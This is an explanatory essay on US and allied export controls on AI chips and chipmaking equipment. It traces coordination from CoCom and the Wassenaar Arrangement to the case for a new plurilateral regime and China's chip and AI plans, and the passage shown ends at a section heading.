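# Export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment as plurilateral controls outside the traditional regimes

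## How export controls work and who makes the tools for advanced chips

Export controls are laws that restrict which goods, software and technical knowledge may leave a country and who may receive them. States have long applied them to weapons and to dual-use goods, which are civilian products that also have military uses. Since October 2022 the United States has also used them to stop China from buying or making the most advanced computer chips, especially those that train and run artificial intelligence (AI). Japan, the Netherlands and several other countries have since adopted their own measures.

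These governments acted outside the four multilateral regimes, the standing groups of countries that agree on common control lists for weapons and dual-use goods. Casey (2023), in *Export Controls—International Coordination*, a report for the US Congress, calls this kind of coordination "plurilateral". It involves a few countries with closely related security interests, whereas a multilateral regime is open to any state that accepts its conditions. In May 2022 Kevin Wolf, a former US export control official, and Emily Weinstein, a researcher, proposed a fifth, plurilateral regime of like-minded countries. The chip controls, which began five months later, are the main test of that idea.

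### What an export control regulates

The simplest export controls apply to specific items. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces the American rules on dual-use goods, keeps a Commerce Control List. Each entry has a code, such as 3A090 for high-performance AI chips. BIS sorts countries into groups, and the destination's group determines whether a shipment needs an export licence, the government's permission to ship. Entries rarely bar an item worldwide, but a control is countrywide if shipments to every buyer in a country need a licence.

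Other controls depend on the buyer or the intended use, whether or not the item is on the control list. The best-known American example is the Entity List. Suppliers need a licence to supply goods under US jurisdiction to the companies and institutions on it. BIS added Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), China's leading maker of lithography machines, in December 2022.

An end-use control depends on what the buyer will do with the item. *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, a 2023 analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), gives an example from the October 2022 rules. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC had some factories making 14-nanometre chips and others making older 28-nanometre chips (a smaller number means finer circuits). Many machines can be used for both. SMIC could still buy such a machine for a 28-nanometre factory,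 but an application to ship the same machine to a 14-nanometre factory would almost certainly fail. This type of control leaves the trade in ordinary chips alone, but the seller has to know what happens inside a customer's plant, and the customer can move a machine from one building to another. A countrywide control avoids these problems but also blocks sales to harmless buyers.

Controls can also cover services. The October 2022 restrictions extended to components, advice and expertise, so American engineers needed a licence to help an advanced Chinese factory, just as American companies needed one to equip it.

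An exporter checks the item's code, its destination, the recipient and the intended use, in that order. If a licence is required, the exporter looks for a licence exception, a standing permission for certain kinds of transaction, and applies to BIS if none is available. The rules usually set in advance how officials will treat the application. Under case-by-case review, they weigh each application. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse by default, which CSIS regards as a ban in practice. Under a policy of denial, they refuse. The standard of review can matter more than the licence requirement itself, and outsiders may never see it. CSIS pointed out that the Dutch government could move from case-by-case review to a presumption of denial without publishing anything.

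How much an export control needs other countries' cooperation depends on its purpose. In 1974 the United States restricted exports of voice-print analysers to governments that imprisoned dissidents. Those governments could buy the devices elsewhere, and Casey concludes that the purpose was to keep American firms out of the business. The chip controls are meant to keep a technology out of a country's hands, and controls of that kind work badly if the buyer can turn to another supplier.

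Acting alone also tends to cost more. Foreign competitors take the lost sales, and customers who come to see American suppliers as unreliable may build their own industry. A 2007 US Defense Department study concluded that strict controls on space technology had helped foreign space industries grow, though Casey notes that some analysts dispute the finding. Good measurements are scarce. A Congressional Research Service survey in 2000 found that existing studies put the direct losses from American export controls anywhere between 0.007% and 0.2% of GDP.

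### From CoCom to the Wassenaar Arrangement

Allies began coordinating export controls at the start of the Cold War. In 1949 British and French officials, worried by Soviet progress towards an atomic bomb, began talks with other European governments about which goods to withhold from the Soviet bloc. By January 1950 the United States and eight European countries had agreed on lists and set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, where their experts met continuously. Despite its name, CoCom was plurilateral in the current sense of the word. It grew to 17 members: the NATO countries except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia.

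CoCom had no founding treaty. Its members agreed on the lists unanimously, and each then wrote the controls into its own law. They kept the committee secret until 1953 and never published the lists. Secrecy helped governments that could not have defended such an arrangement at home, and it gave Moscow less to retaliate against. Each member knew what the others were refusing to sell, so it could give up trade with less fear that another member would quietly take it.

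Two rules made the committee stronger than any of its successors. A member that wanted to sell certain highly controlled goods to a proscribed country needed a "general exception", which required every other member's consent, so each government could veto individual sales by the others. Under the no-undercut rule, once one member had refused a licence for a product to a particular country, no other member could grant one. The United States' partners noticed that it applied for more exceptions than any other member and also cast more vetoes.

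CoCom's members argued throughout about what the controls were for. American policymakers often wanted a near-total embargo that would slow the whole Soviet economy. The United States had little trade to lose, since its exports to Eastern Europe fell from $350 million in 1947 to under $10 million in 1952 and its economy depended little on exports. European governments had more to lose and preferred to restrict only goods with a clear military purpose. The Korean War and American pressure, applied through aid, led them to accept a broad embargo for a few years, but by the mid-1950s CoCom was shortening its lists. It kept to the narrower European approach for most of the next forty years.

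After the Soviet collapse, Western European governments wanted to bring Russia into the world economy and saw CoCom as an obstacle. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *About Us* page, the 17 members decided in November 1993 to close the committee, which ceased to exist on 31 March 1994. They kept applying its control lists nationally while they negotiated a successor, and in September 1995 they admitted Russia, Poland, Hungary, the Czech Republic and Slovakia to the talks. The Wassenaar Arrangement, named after the suburb of The Hague where the negotiators reached agreement, began work in 1996 with 33 founding members.

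The Wassenaar Arrangement joined three older regimes: the Nuclear Suppliers Group (1974), the Australia Group for chemical and biological weapons (1985) and the Missile Technology Control Regime (1987). Wassenaar covers conventional arms and a broad range of dual-use goods, including electronics and computers, so chips and chipmaking machines would normally fall under it. Unlike CoCom, the four regimes are meant to stop particular kinds of weapons from spreading and to include as many participants as possible, and they formally target no country.

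In the Wassenaar Arrangement's founding text, the *Initial Elements* (1996), members agreed that their cooperation would not be "directed against any state or group of states" and would not impede genuine civil trade. Each member decides for itself whether to approve a sale, and one member's refusal does not bind the others. A member that approves a sale essentially identical to one that another member refused in the past three years need only notify the others within 60 days. Wassenaar has no equivalent of CoCom's vetoes or its no-undercut rule.

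The Wassenaar Arrangement kept CoCom's unanimity rule but has a much larger and more varied membership. Its 42 members make every decision by consensus, including each change to the control lists and each admission of a new member. Russia is a member and has blocked list updates since 2022. China is not a member. Taiwan, Singapore and Israel, which all have substantial chip industries, are also outside, as CSIS's *Toward a New Multilateral Export Control Regime* pointed out soon after the October 2022 rules.

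Wassenaar was therefore poorly suited to the controls Washington wanted in 2022. Traditional controls cover weapons and the dual-use goods needed to make or use them. Limits on a rival's chip industry are non-traditional controls, a category that also includes measures to secure supply chains or prevent human rights abuses. Wassenaar's members have said that it targets no country, and any one of them can keep an item off the list by objecting. *It Takes More Than Two to Tango*, a 2026 Just Security article arguing for a new group, calls the arrangement "a regulatory floor, not a ceiling", since members can still impose stricter controls on their own.

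### American rules for goods made abroad

When one government imposes stricter export controls than others, foreign suppliers may still sell what it restricts. The United States has dealt with this partly through persuasion and partly by claiming jurisdiction over products that never enter the country. It claims this jurisdiction mainly through two rules, one based on what a foreign product contains and the other on what its maker used to produce it.

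Under the de minimis rule, a foreign product falls under the American regulations once controlled American content exceeds a set share of its value. BIS's *§ 734.4 De minimis U.S. content* (2025) sets that share at 25% for most destinations and 10% for a few heavily sanctioned ones. BIS's *De minimis Rules Guidelines* (2015) define "controlled content" as American items that would themselves require a licence, or a licence exception, to go to the product's final destination.

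Suppose a German firm sells a measuring instrument for $1 million to a laboratory in China. It contains $300,000 worth of American parts. Of these, $200,000 worth would need a licence if someone shipped them to China separately, and the rest are everyday parts that would not. The controlled share is

$200,000 ÷ $1,000,000 = 20%,

and the American regulations do not apply. If the German firm switches to dearer American sensors and the controlled parts reach $260,000, the share is 26%. The instrument is now "subject to the EAR", the Export Administration Regulations that BIS administers, and the firm must work out whether this sale needs an American licence. For a customer in North Korea the sum comes out differently from the start, since the everyday parts count too and the limit is 10%.

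Foreign firms can respond by designing American parts out of their products. BIS has made that much harder for chipmaking tools by removing the threshold for American content. Under the January 2025 version of the rules, there is no minimum for certain lithography machines bound for factories that make the most advanced chips. There is also none for a range of other tools bound for China that contain American integrated circuits, so a single such circuit is enough to bring a tool under American controls, subject to exemptions. Allies can displace the lithography provision with controls of their own, because it does not apply if the country from which the machine is first exported has the item on its own control list. BIS notes that Japan listed such equipment in July 2023.

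The foreign direct product rule applies to items because of how they are made, so a foreign-made item with no American content can fall under American jurisdiction. This happens if the item is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is itself such a product. BIS has written several versions of the rule. Some apply to sales to companies with a particular marking on the Entity List, one covers supercomputers, and in December 2024 BIS added versions for chipmaking equipment. The version for AI chips, in BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* (2024), shows how they work.

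Take a British company that designs an AI chip and has it made in Taiwan. The chip has no American parts, so the de minimis share is zero. The factory, however, uses an etching machine built on American technology. Three tests decide the case in the text of November 2024:

1. Does the chip come from a plant, or a "major component" of a plant, that is the direct product of listed American technology or software? Any equipment essential to production counts as a major component, testing equipment included, and it makes no difference in which country the machine was assembled. The etcher meets this test.
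2. Is the chip itself of a controlled type? If its performance puts it under code 3A090, it is.
3. Does the seller have "knowledge" that the chip is going to one of the listed country groups, which include China, or to a company anywhere in the world whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another arms-embargoed country?

If the answer is yes each time, the chip is subject to the EAR, and the British company has to check whether it needs a US licence. A sale to a data centre in France would fail the third test and stay outside the rule if the data centre belonged to a French company, but not if it belonged to a Chinese one.

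The US claim of jurisdiction is very broad because American machines are used nearly everywhere in the industry. CSIS called them essential to almost every chip factory in China, and factories in Taiwan and South Korea also rely on them. Enforcement is weaker because BIS has to learn of a sale between two foreign companies, and then needs either leverage over the seller or help from the seller's government. Just Security judged that enforcement of the rule against chipmaking equipment remained limited as long as allies' regulations did not match those of the United States.

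### How an AI chip is made, and by whom

Engineers first design an advanced chip by laying out billions of transistors with specialised software, most of it from American companies. The leading designers of AI processors are also American, and they generally own no advanced factories. Companies called foundries make chips to other companies' designs. Lapedus, in *TSMC Gains Foundry Share But Others Lose Ground*, lists Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and Apple among the customers of the largest foundry, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC).

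TSMC's share of world foundry revenue rose from 64.4% in 2024 to 69.9% in 2025, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC rides AI wave to net nearly 70% of global foundry market* (2026). TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) puts it at 72.5% for the second quarter of 2026. In that quarter, Samsung of South Korea had 5.9%, China's SMIC 5.4%, UMC of Taiwan 3.9% and the American firm GlobalFoundries 3.2%. Zeng (2026), in *Foundry 2.0*, expects TSMC to have 44% of a wider market that also includes activities such as packaging and testing.

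Revenue shares make frontier chipmaking look less concentrated than it is, because they combine AI processors with cheap chips for cars and household goods. *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대* (박, 2026) reports that TSMC earned 79% of its wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026 from processes of 7 nanometres and finer. At 2 nanometres, the newest generation, TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) names only Intel and Samsung as challengers. SMIC's revenue grew by 20% in a single quarter and nearly caught up with Samsung's, but TrendForce attributes the growth to consumer electronics, networking products, memory shortages and the auxiliary chips that surround AI processors. The growth is therefore little guide to whether SMIC can make the processors themselves.

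A chip factory puts each silicon wafer through the same cycle of steps dozens of times. A deposition machine lays down a film a few atoms or molecules thick. Another machine coats the wafer with resist, a light-sensitive chemical. A lithography machine then prints the circuit pattern on the resist by shining light through a photomask, a plate that carries the pattern. An etching machine removes the material that the resist leaves exposed, and inspection tools check for defects before the next layer.

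Lithography limits how fine a chip's pattern can be, and that limit depends largely on the wavelength of the light. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Three kinds of deep ultraviolet (DUV) machine rank below them, and the best is the immersion type, which has a layer of water between the lens and the wafer. The oldest machines still in common use, called i-line, date from the 1980s. A factory without EUV can make somewhat finer patterns by multi-patterning, which splits one fine pattern over several exposures on an immersion machine. This takes more time and spoils more chips, but governments came to care about immersion machines as well as EUV because it is possible.

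ASML, a Dutch company, is the only commercial supplier of EUV machines. It also leads in DUV, where its competitors are the Japanese firms Nikon and Canon. According to CSIS, the Netherlands and Japan together held more than 99% of the 2019 market for lithography scanners and steppers, the machines that expose the wafer. In early 2023 the Chinese company SMEE offered only the less capable types of DUV machine, and CSIS put it more than fifteen years behind in the chips its machines could produce. Japan also dominates in tools that apply and develop resist and tools that write photomasks, and it excels in the ultra-pure chemicals that all chipmakers use.

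Three American companies, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, are the main makers of deposition, etching and inspection tools. Accounts differ on how hard these tools are to replace. CSIS reported that in October 2022 BIS had picked out 11 types of advanced equipment that had no foreign substitute. Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, said his Chinese customers could find some alternatives for deposition in Japan, and for measurement in the Netherlands, Japan and elsewhere. Both claims can be true, because BIS chose narrow types of machine and Wennink meant whole categories. Still, the American hold on these tools looks weaker than the Dutch and Japanese hold on lithography, and CSIS ranked them the same way.

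An AI processor also needs memory that can supply data as fast as it computes. Ordinary working memory, or DRAM, comes largely from three firms. In the third quarter of 2026, the South Korean companies Samsung and SK hynix had 37.8% and 28.7% of DRAM revenue, and the American company Micron had 20.6%, according to *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장* (박, 2026). The market for high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of DRAM chips that sits beside the processor, is even more concentrated. *Samsung Narrows SK hynix's HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives rounded revenue shares of 50% for SK hynix, 33% for Samsung and 18% for Micron in the second quarter. Samsung may since have overtaken SK hynix. The investment bank Bernstein estimates from regional export statistics that Samsung sold $8.7 billion of HBM in the third quarter and SK hynix $7.6 billion, according to *삼성전자,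 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (권, 2026). Their ranking hardly matters for export controls, because both companies are South Korean.

Packaging, the last step, was once cheap, but an AI processor works only if thousands of very short connections join it to its memory, and making them takes equipment and skill close to those of chipmaking itself. TSMC leads here too, with its CoWoS process, which mounts the processor and HBM side by side on a common base. Zeng cites demand for CoWoS as one reason for TSMC's rising share.

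A factory needs every one of these steps, so a government whose companies control a single step can in principle stop the whole line. It can seldom keep the line stopped alone, because foreign companies may start supplying what it has banned, which is known as backfilling. According to CSIS, Dutch and Japanese equipment makers had little reason before 2022 to challenge American companies in the categories those companies dominated, since the research would have cost billions of dollars for a small and unprofitable share of the market. But if American firms had to leave China, a foreign newcomer could have that large market to itself, and the same investment might be profitable. Backfilling also occurred in the 1990s, when China began a state project to make its own chips, and Japanese, Dutch and German manufacturers sold it sensitive equipment before American regulators had finished discussing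 their own firms' applications.

CSIS thought that China would need decades to replace the American machines on its own, but that its factories could be running again in a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. These are one think tank's judgements, and "decades" may well be too long. Even so, the difference between the two estimates is the basic argument for joint controls.

Few governments would have to take part in a group on chipmaking equipment. Just Security proposes six: the United States, Japan, the Netherlands, Germany, South Korea and Taiwan. All of them belong to Wassenaar except Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. Russia is also a member and can block any change to Wassenaar's control list, even though it supplies none of the machines that an advanced chip factory needs.

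## The case for a new export control regime, 2018 to 2022

Wolf and Weinstein proposed a new export control regime in *COCOM's daughter?*, a 2022 article in the trade journal WorldECR. They wanted a way to do what Congress had asked for in 2018, which was to impose controls beyond the existing regimes' lists and have allies join in them.

Congress had gradually come to favour joint controls, as Casey shows. The Export Control Act of 1949 did not mention coordination with other countries. A 1969 act made it American policy to cooperate as far as possible with treaty allies, and a 1979 act extended this policy to all nations. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), the basis of BIS's present powers, refers to coordination more often than any of its predecessors.

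ECRA's statement of policy, in *Title 50* of the U.S. Code, describes multilateral controls as "most effective" and unilateral ones as generally less effective when buyers can easily get the item from foreign sources. The president must seek other governments' cooperation in imposing consistent controls. Congress also wanted officials to identify emerging technologies that matter to national security and restrict them where necessary, in addition to updating the regimes' lists as usual. Governments had no forum for agreeing on such additions, and Congress did not define the purpose of these additions. Wolf's testimony to a Senate committee, *Advancing National Security and Foreign Policy Through Sanctions* (2023), pointed out that neither the Trump administration nor the Biden administration in its first year defined it.

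In the meantime the United States acted alone. In 2019 BIS put the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei on the Entity List. Huawei kept obtaining advanced chips by ordering them from foreign foundries that used American equipment, so in 2020 BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to chips made for Huawei. It could do this without waiting for Taiwan, South Korea or Japan to adopt their own controls or endorse the American ones.

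Few allies could have matched these measures under their own laws. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2022), the American chip industry's trade body, reviewed the laws of nine countries with chip industries shortly before Russia invaded Ukraine. These countries generally required a licence only for items on one of the regimes' lists, and usually approved the sale, to China as elsewhere, unless they saw a risk of military use. None of the nine could impose general controls on unlisted goods for particular buyers or uses, except to stop the spread of weapons. South Korea and Taiwan could restrict the transfer of some chip technology through outbound investments, but the laws that allowed this did not cover ordinary sales. EU members could, however, control unlisted items on grounds of "public security" or human rights, though none had used the public security ground against a particular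 country.

Wolf regards these legal limits as the main obstacle to joint controls. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* (2025) finds that allies often lack anything like the Entity List or the foreign direct product rule, but that most can restrict some advanced chips and chipmaking equipment outside the regimes. Missing powers alone therefore do not explain why allies have not followed Washington. The unused EU clause supports this reading. Governments probably lacked the will more than the legal authority to control listed machines, but they lacked both when it came to controls on named companies.

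### The coalition against Russia

American officials had tried persuasion too. In 2018 the State Department brought 15 like-minded countries into a forum called Multilateral Action on Sensitive Technologies, hoping to make them more cautious about Chinese purchases. In September 2021 the United States and the EU held the first meeting of their Trade and Technology Council, in Pittsburgh, and set up a working group on export controls.

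The United States and the European Union set out their commitments in the White House's *U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council Inaugural Joint Statement* (2021). They shared a concern about the "civil-military fusion policies of certain actors", meaning policies that put civilian technology to military use, but did not name China. They recognised the value of consulting each other, "where appropriate and feasible", before either introduced controls outside the regimes. They also accepted the need for controls on technology that could be used to abuse human rights, such as surveillance tools.

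According to Wolf and Weinstein, this was the first time since the Cold War that any other government or international body had publicly stated a need for non-traditional controls. That reading is generous, because outside human rights the two sides promised only to discuss such controls, and they added that export controls should not unduly disrupt supply chains.

Five months later Russia invaded Ukraine, and the allies went well beyond consultation. BIS's *Implementation of Sanctions Against Russia Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2022) set out the American measures, which took effect on 24 February 2022, the day of the invasion. BIS required a licence for everything in seven of the ten categories of its control list, from electronics to aerospace, and set a policy of denial with a few exceptions, such as flight safety and humanitarian needs. It also wrote two new foreign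 direct product rules, one for Russia as a whole and one for Russian military users. BIS expected about 2,000 extra licence applications a year for foreign-made goods under the countrywide rule, compared with 350 for items already under American jurisdiction.

Foreign companies would therefore have borne much of the burden, but BIS exempted countries that committed to "substantially similar" controls of their own. The first list had 32 countries: the 27 EU members, Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Some received the exemption before they had put any controls in place. BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 746* (2024) lists 38 governments. South Korea joined in March 2022, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland in April, and Taiwan in February 2023. Israel and Singapore, which also make chips, are not on the list.

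The partners' controls did not fully match. Besides the controls tied to the exemption, the United States and the EU each restricted many other goods without formal coordination. Casey cites a 2022 calculation by Ricardo Hausmann and colleagues that, of the product categories either side had sanctioned, both had sanctioned about 50%, the EU alone 31% and the United States alone 19%. Officials spent much of the first year bringing the lists closer together.

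Enforcing the controls was harder. BIS's *Russia Export Controls Communique* (2024) described regular meetings with the EU, Japan and the United Kingdom, a G7 group for enforcement officials, and a shared list of the goods Russia most wanted, identified by customs codes familiar to shippers. BIS acknowledged that the controls had slowed Russia but not stopped it, and that Russia was getting goods through traders in third countries. It had put more than 200 companies outside Russia on the Entity List for their part in this trade.

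### What Wolf and Weinstein proposed

Wolf and Weinstein, writing in the first months of this effort, feared that its spirit would fade unless governments built it into their laws, budgets and routines. They wanted a new regime of "techno-democracies", meaning democracies with advanced technology industries, alongside the four existing regimes.

Proponents of a new regime argued that Russia's veto and narrow mandates also hampered regimes other than Wassenaar. Russia belonged to three of the four regimes, and none of the three could expel it without its consent. It chaired the Missile Technology Control Regime in 2022. The Trump administration had persuaded the regimes to control 37 emerging technologies, but only ones that fitted the regimes' existing purposes.

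A proposed control would fall within the new regime's scope if it met either of two conditions:

- It would serve a traditional aim of an existing regime that the membership of Russia and its allies was blocking.
- It would address a non-traditional problem of national security, economic security or human rights that coordinated export controls could help to solve.

A missile technology list update that Russia had vetoed would meet the first condition. A limit on chipmaking machines meant to hold back China's chip industry could qualify only under the second.

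Wolf and Weinstein named four main non-traditional objectives. Members would respond to China's pursuit of dominance in key technologies where it threatened, or could threaten, national security. They would also make their supply chains more resilient, stop the misuse of commercial technology for human rights abuses, and counter Chinese and Russian civil-military fusion. Wolf and Weinstein listed as an open question whether any export control could make supply chains more secure.

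They expected that pursuing all these objectives at once would fail, so they suggested starting with what governments had already agreed. Willing allies would first sign a common document setting out their controls on Russia, then adopt a charter like that of the US-EU working group but with the Pacific allies included. To show that the regime worked, they would quickly agree on a first new control, most likely a licence requirement for unlisted goods going to military users in countries under arms embargoes. The United States and some allies already had such rules for China and Russia and would mainly have to align them. Washington did not follow this order. Its chip rules of October 2022 took up the most contested objective before any charter existed.

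The paper briefly but firmly ruled out using the regime as a tool of "mercantilist, protectionist, or other purely trade policies". It acknowledged that it would be hard to tell when a control on ordinary commercial goods crossed that line, but said a clear mandate would make this possible. Yet it left open when a control with strategic economic aims is a legitimate security measure, calling the question critical and difficult, and offered no test for deciding. An export ban is an unusual way to protect a country's own companies, because it costs them sales. But Wolf later reported that allies suspected Washington of wanting controls that would leave American firms better off than theirs. A clear mandate would not settle that, because governments could still argue over which products to list.

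The article also leaves out who the first members would be and how they would make decisions. If every member had a veto, the regime could become as slow as Wassenaar, though a small group would have fewer vetoes to overcome. American officials still took up the idea. In July, Fortnam (2022) reported in *New export control regime requirements* that Alan Estevez, the head of BIS, had told Congress of talks with allies about a fifth regime. Several former Commerce Department officials wanted it limited to a few countries that produced the sensitive technologies.

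### Seven features of the proposed regime

Wolf and Weinstein did not number their requirements, but their article yields seven features against which to judge later measures:

1. A shared list of items outside the regimes. Members would choose goods, software and technology together, and each would control them under its own law.
2. The ability to target named countries. Governments would need laws that let them treat China or Russia differently from other destinations.
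3. Legal authority for end-user and end-use controls. Many of the goods in question are widely available and mostly harmless, so a list alone would block too much or too little.
4. Matching licensing policy. Two governments can list the same machine while one refuses every application and the other approves most of them.
5. Joint enforcement with adequate staff. The authors thought that even the American system needed more people, and that allied agencies were much further behind.
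6. Easier trade among members. They would remove needless licensing barriers between themselves, and most American extraterritorial rules would not apply to exports from member countries.
7. A standing charter or body. This separates a regime from a series of deals about particular products.

The coalition against Russia had some of these features. Its members targeted a named country, shared part of a list, cooperated on enforcement and were exempt from the new American rules for foreign-made goods. It had no charter, and BIS exempted countries that adopted similar controls but did not require them to make similar decisions on licences.

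The coalition's legal basis was also weaker than the 2022 article suggests. The article presents the coalition as proof that allies could change their export control laws. In 2023 Wolf added that most allies had acted under their sanctions laws, because their export control laws did not give them enough authority even after Russia invaded Ukraine. The power to restrict trade with Russia as a sanction does not by itself allow a government to restrict exports of chipmaking machines to China.

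Wolf therefore proposed a fallback in *Plurilateral Controls and a New Export Control Regime Are Needed*, an edited version of his testimony published in the *Fletcher Security Review*. The G7 countries could adopt ten standards for their export control agencies whether or not a regime followed. The standards cover many of the same subjects, including powers over unlisted goods, named countries and particular users, coordinated licensing, and intelligence sharing. They would not create a standing body.

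Investment screening was one encouraging precedent. In 2018 Congress told the administration to help allies set up systems for screening foreign investment. Only 11 EU members had such a system in 2017, but by early 2023, 25 of the 27 either had one or were creating one. Export controls are a harder request because they require a country's own companies to give up sales.

### Effective and not counterproductive

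Wolf judges an export control by whether it is effective and "not counterproductive." An effective control prevents the intended targets from getting the item from any source, or makes it harder for them to do so. A control is counterproductive if foreign competitors gain enough from the lost American sales to out-innovate or displace the American companies. Wolf accepts that a government may act alone to object to human rights abuses or to respond to an urgent danger, especially one to soldiers, but he thinks even these controls will work better once other countries adopt them.

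Backfilling can make a control fail both tests, as this example with invented numbers shows. Two companies, Alpha in country A and Beta in country B, make the same machine, which sells for $10 million. A third country buys 100 machines a year, 80 from Alpha and 20 from Beta. Alpha sells another 120 a year elsewhere, and Beta another 80. Each company spends 15% of its revenue on research. Country A then bans Alpha from selling to the third country. Beta can supply only 50 machines there in the first year, but by the third year it has the capacity to supply all 100.

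| Situation | Machines the buyer gets | Alpha's revenue | Alpha's research | Beta's revenue | Beta's research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the ban | 100 | $2.0 billion | $300 million | $1.0 billion | $150 million |
| A bans alone, year 1 | 50 | $1.2 billion | $180 million | $1.3 billion | $195 million |
| A bans alone, year 3 | 100 | $1.2 billion | $180 million | $1.8 billion | $270 million |
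| A and B both ban | 0 | $1.2 billion | $180 million | $0.8 billion | $120 million |

In the first year the ban halves the buyer's supply, and country A's officials might call it a success. By the third year the buyer's supply has fully recovered, and Beta, which used to spend half as much on research as Alpha, spends 50 percent more than Alpha. If country B joins the ban, neither company sells to the buyer, so neither gains the other's lost sales.

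How fast this happens depends on how quickly Beta can expand and whether its machines are as good. The example also assumes the buyer cannot make its own machines. A joint ban stops companies in the member countries from replacing one another as suppliers, but it leaves the whole market to any toolmaker in the buyer's country that can learn to serve it.

Country A could instead claim jurisdiction over Beta's machines because they contain Country A's parts or are based on its technology. Wolf expects this to work for some years at most, since the rule gives Beta a reason to buy parts elsewhere. He also doubts that anyone could write a foreign direct product rule for AI software, data sets or algorithms, because the United States controls no input to them that everyone else needs.

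### The objections to a fifth regime

Most of the responses Wolf and Weinstein received were polite explanations of why a new regime would be too difficult or unnecessary. Wolf described nine such objections to the Senate committee and replied to each.

Four objections concerned the work of creating a new regime. The first was that officials had no time or staff to spare after the Russian measures. Wolf conceded the shortage of staff and wanted legislatures to pay for more. The second was that no country had a clear vision of which technologies and members the regime should include. Wolf told governments to agree on one, noting that a fairly small group of allies makes most of the important technologies. The third was that negotiating a new regime might harm the arms control work of the existing ones, but he saw no reason why a government could not do both at the same time. The fourth was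 that reforming Wassenaar would be a better use of the effort, and he answered it by pointing to Russia's veto there.

Three more objections were about diplomacy. The first was that Beijing could tell non-aligned countries that a club of rich countries was hoarding technology. Wolf replied that Beijing would say this in any case. The second was that allied officials disliked "naming and shaming" particular countries or companies. Wolf pointed out that a United Nations resolution already requires all states to have end-user controls, although in his view only the United States had complied. The third was that China might retaliate against companies from member states. Wolf accepted that this fear was legitimate, but answered that governments adopt export controls for higher principles despite the costs.

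That answer is weak for a country that sells a great deal to China, and a public charter might increase its exposure. CoCom's members could deny what they were doing, at least at first. Casey observes that the foreign direct product rule offers similar cover, because a government can let Washington restrict its companies without endorsing the restriction. Wolf said in a 2022 interview that some allies resent American jurisdiction over their firms, while others are privately pleased that the United States is doing what they lack the law or the political will to do. Governments in the second group may prefer having the United States restrict their companies to joining a new regime.

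The two remaining objections are that countries have no incentive to join and that consensus does not last. In the example above, Beta earns $1.8 billion a year if country B stays out and $0.8 billion if it joins. That $1 billion difference is five times what Beta sold to the buyer before the ban. Wolf called it unprincipled to let the United States impose controls and then take its customers. That may be true, but Beta would still earn less if country B joined. Wolf also promised members easier trade and better market access, and criticised the Biden administration for not discussing such "carrots" in public.

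The United States has a mixed record of delivering these benefits. Under an earlier law, the president was to certify countries with good enough export controls, and most American exports to them would then need no licence. The executive branch had certified no countries when the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* appeared in 1991. In 2022, BIS exempted 32 countries at once, but from a burden it had created in the same rule. Such exemptions are valuable only if the United States is ready to enforce its extraterritorial rules against countries that stay out, and they lose value as foreign companies remove American technology from their products.

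The last objection is that security interests change quickly, so governments should make separate arrangements for each technology and country. Wolf agreed with starting this way, and expected a regime's mandate to evolve as its members worked together. Agreement on Russia proved fairly durable. The coalition was still gaining members a year after the invasion, and Mondaq's *Current State of US Export Controls* (2025) describes American controls still in force in December 2025.

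Wider consultation held up less well, as Washington drew back from it. In March 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the new head of BIS, said he meant to avoid time-consuming formal talks with allies, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Democratic Lawmakers Fear BIS Will Harm Export Controls by Cutting Consultations* (2025). Two months later two Democratic members of Congress asked the Commerce Department whether it still took part in the forum of 2018 and the US-EU council, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Democrats Probing BIS Plan to Pivot Away From Export Control Forums* (2025). CoCom lasted 44 years without a founding treaty, and a charter could hardly have prevented Washington's retreat, though it would have made it more conspicuous.

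## The American chip rules of 2022 and 2023 and the Chinese plans they target

Wolf and Weinstein wanted their regime to respond to China's pursuit of dominance in key technologies. The Chinese government had set out its ambitions for chips and AI in a series of public plans, most of which included dates and figures.

### What China set out to do

In June 2014 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued an outline for the chip industry. It called for Chinese factories to make 16- and 14-nanometre chips in volume by 2020, and for the main parts of the industry to reach an advanced international level by 2030. Later that year the government set up an investment fund, usually known as the Big Fund, with about 139 billion yuan (some $22 billion) to buy stakes in chipmakers and their suppliers. A second fund of about 204 billion yuan followed in 2019, and a third of 344 billion yuan in 2024.

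*Made in China 2025*, the State Council's 2015 plan for upgrading manufacturing, put information technology, including chips, first among ten priority sectors. It called for China to supply 40% of its own "core basic components" and key materials by 2020, and 70% by 2025. The 70% target applies to components and materials across manufacturing, though commentators often quote it as a target for chips alone.

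Under the State Council's AI plan of July 2017, China was to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025, and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than a trillion yuan.

China pursued military-civil fusion alongside these plans. Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in 2015 and took charge of a new commission for it in 2017. The AI plan applies this policy by calling for AI technology to move in both directions between civilian and military users and to support command decisions, war games and defence equipment.

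These plans show that China wanted its own chip industry and a leading place in AI well before October 2022, so the American controls cannot have created either ambition, though they may have made both more urgent. Such plans are poor evidence of what ministries and companies later achieved.

### "As large of a lead as possible"

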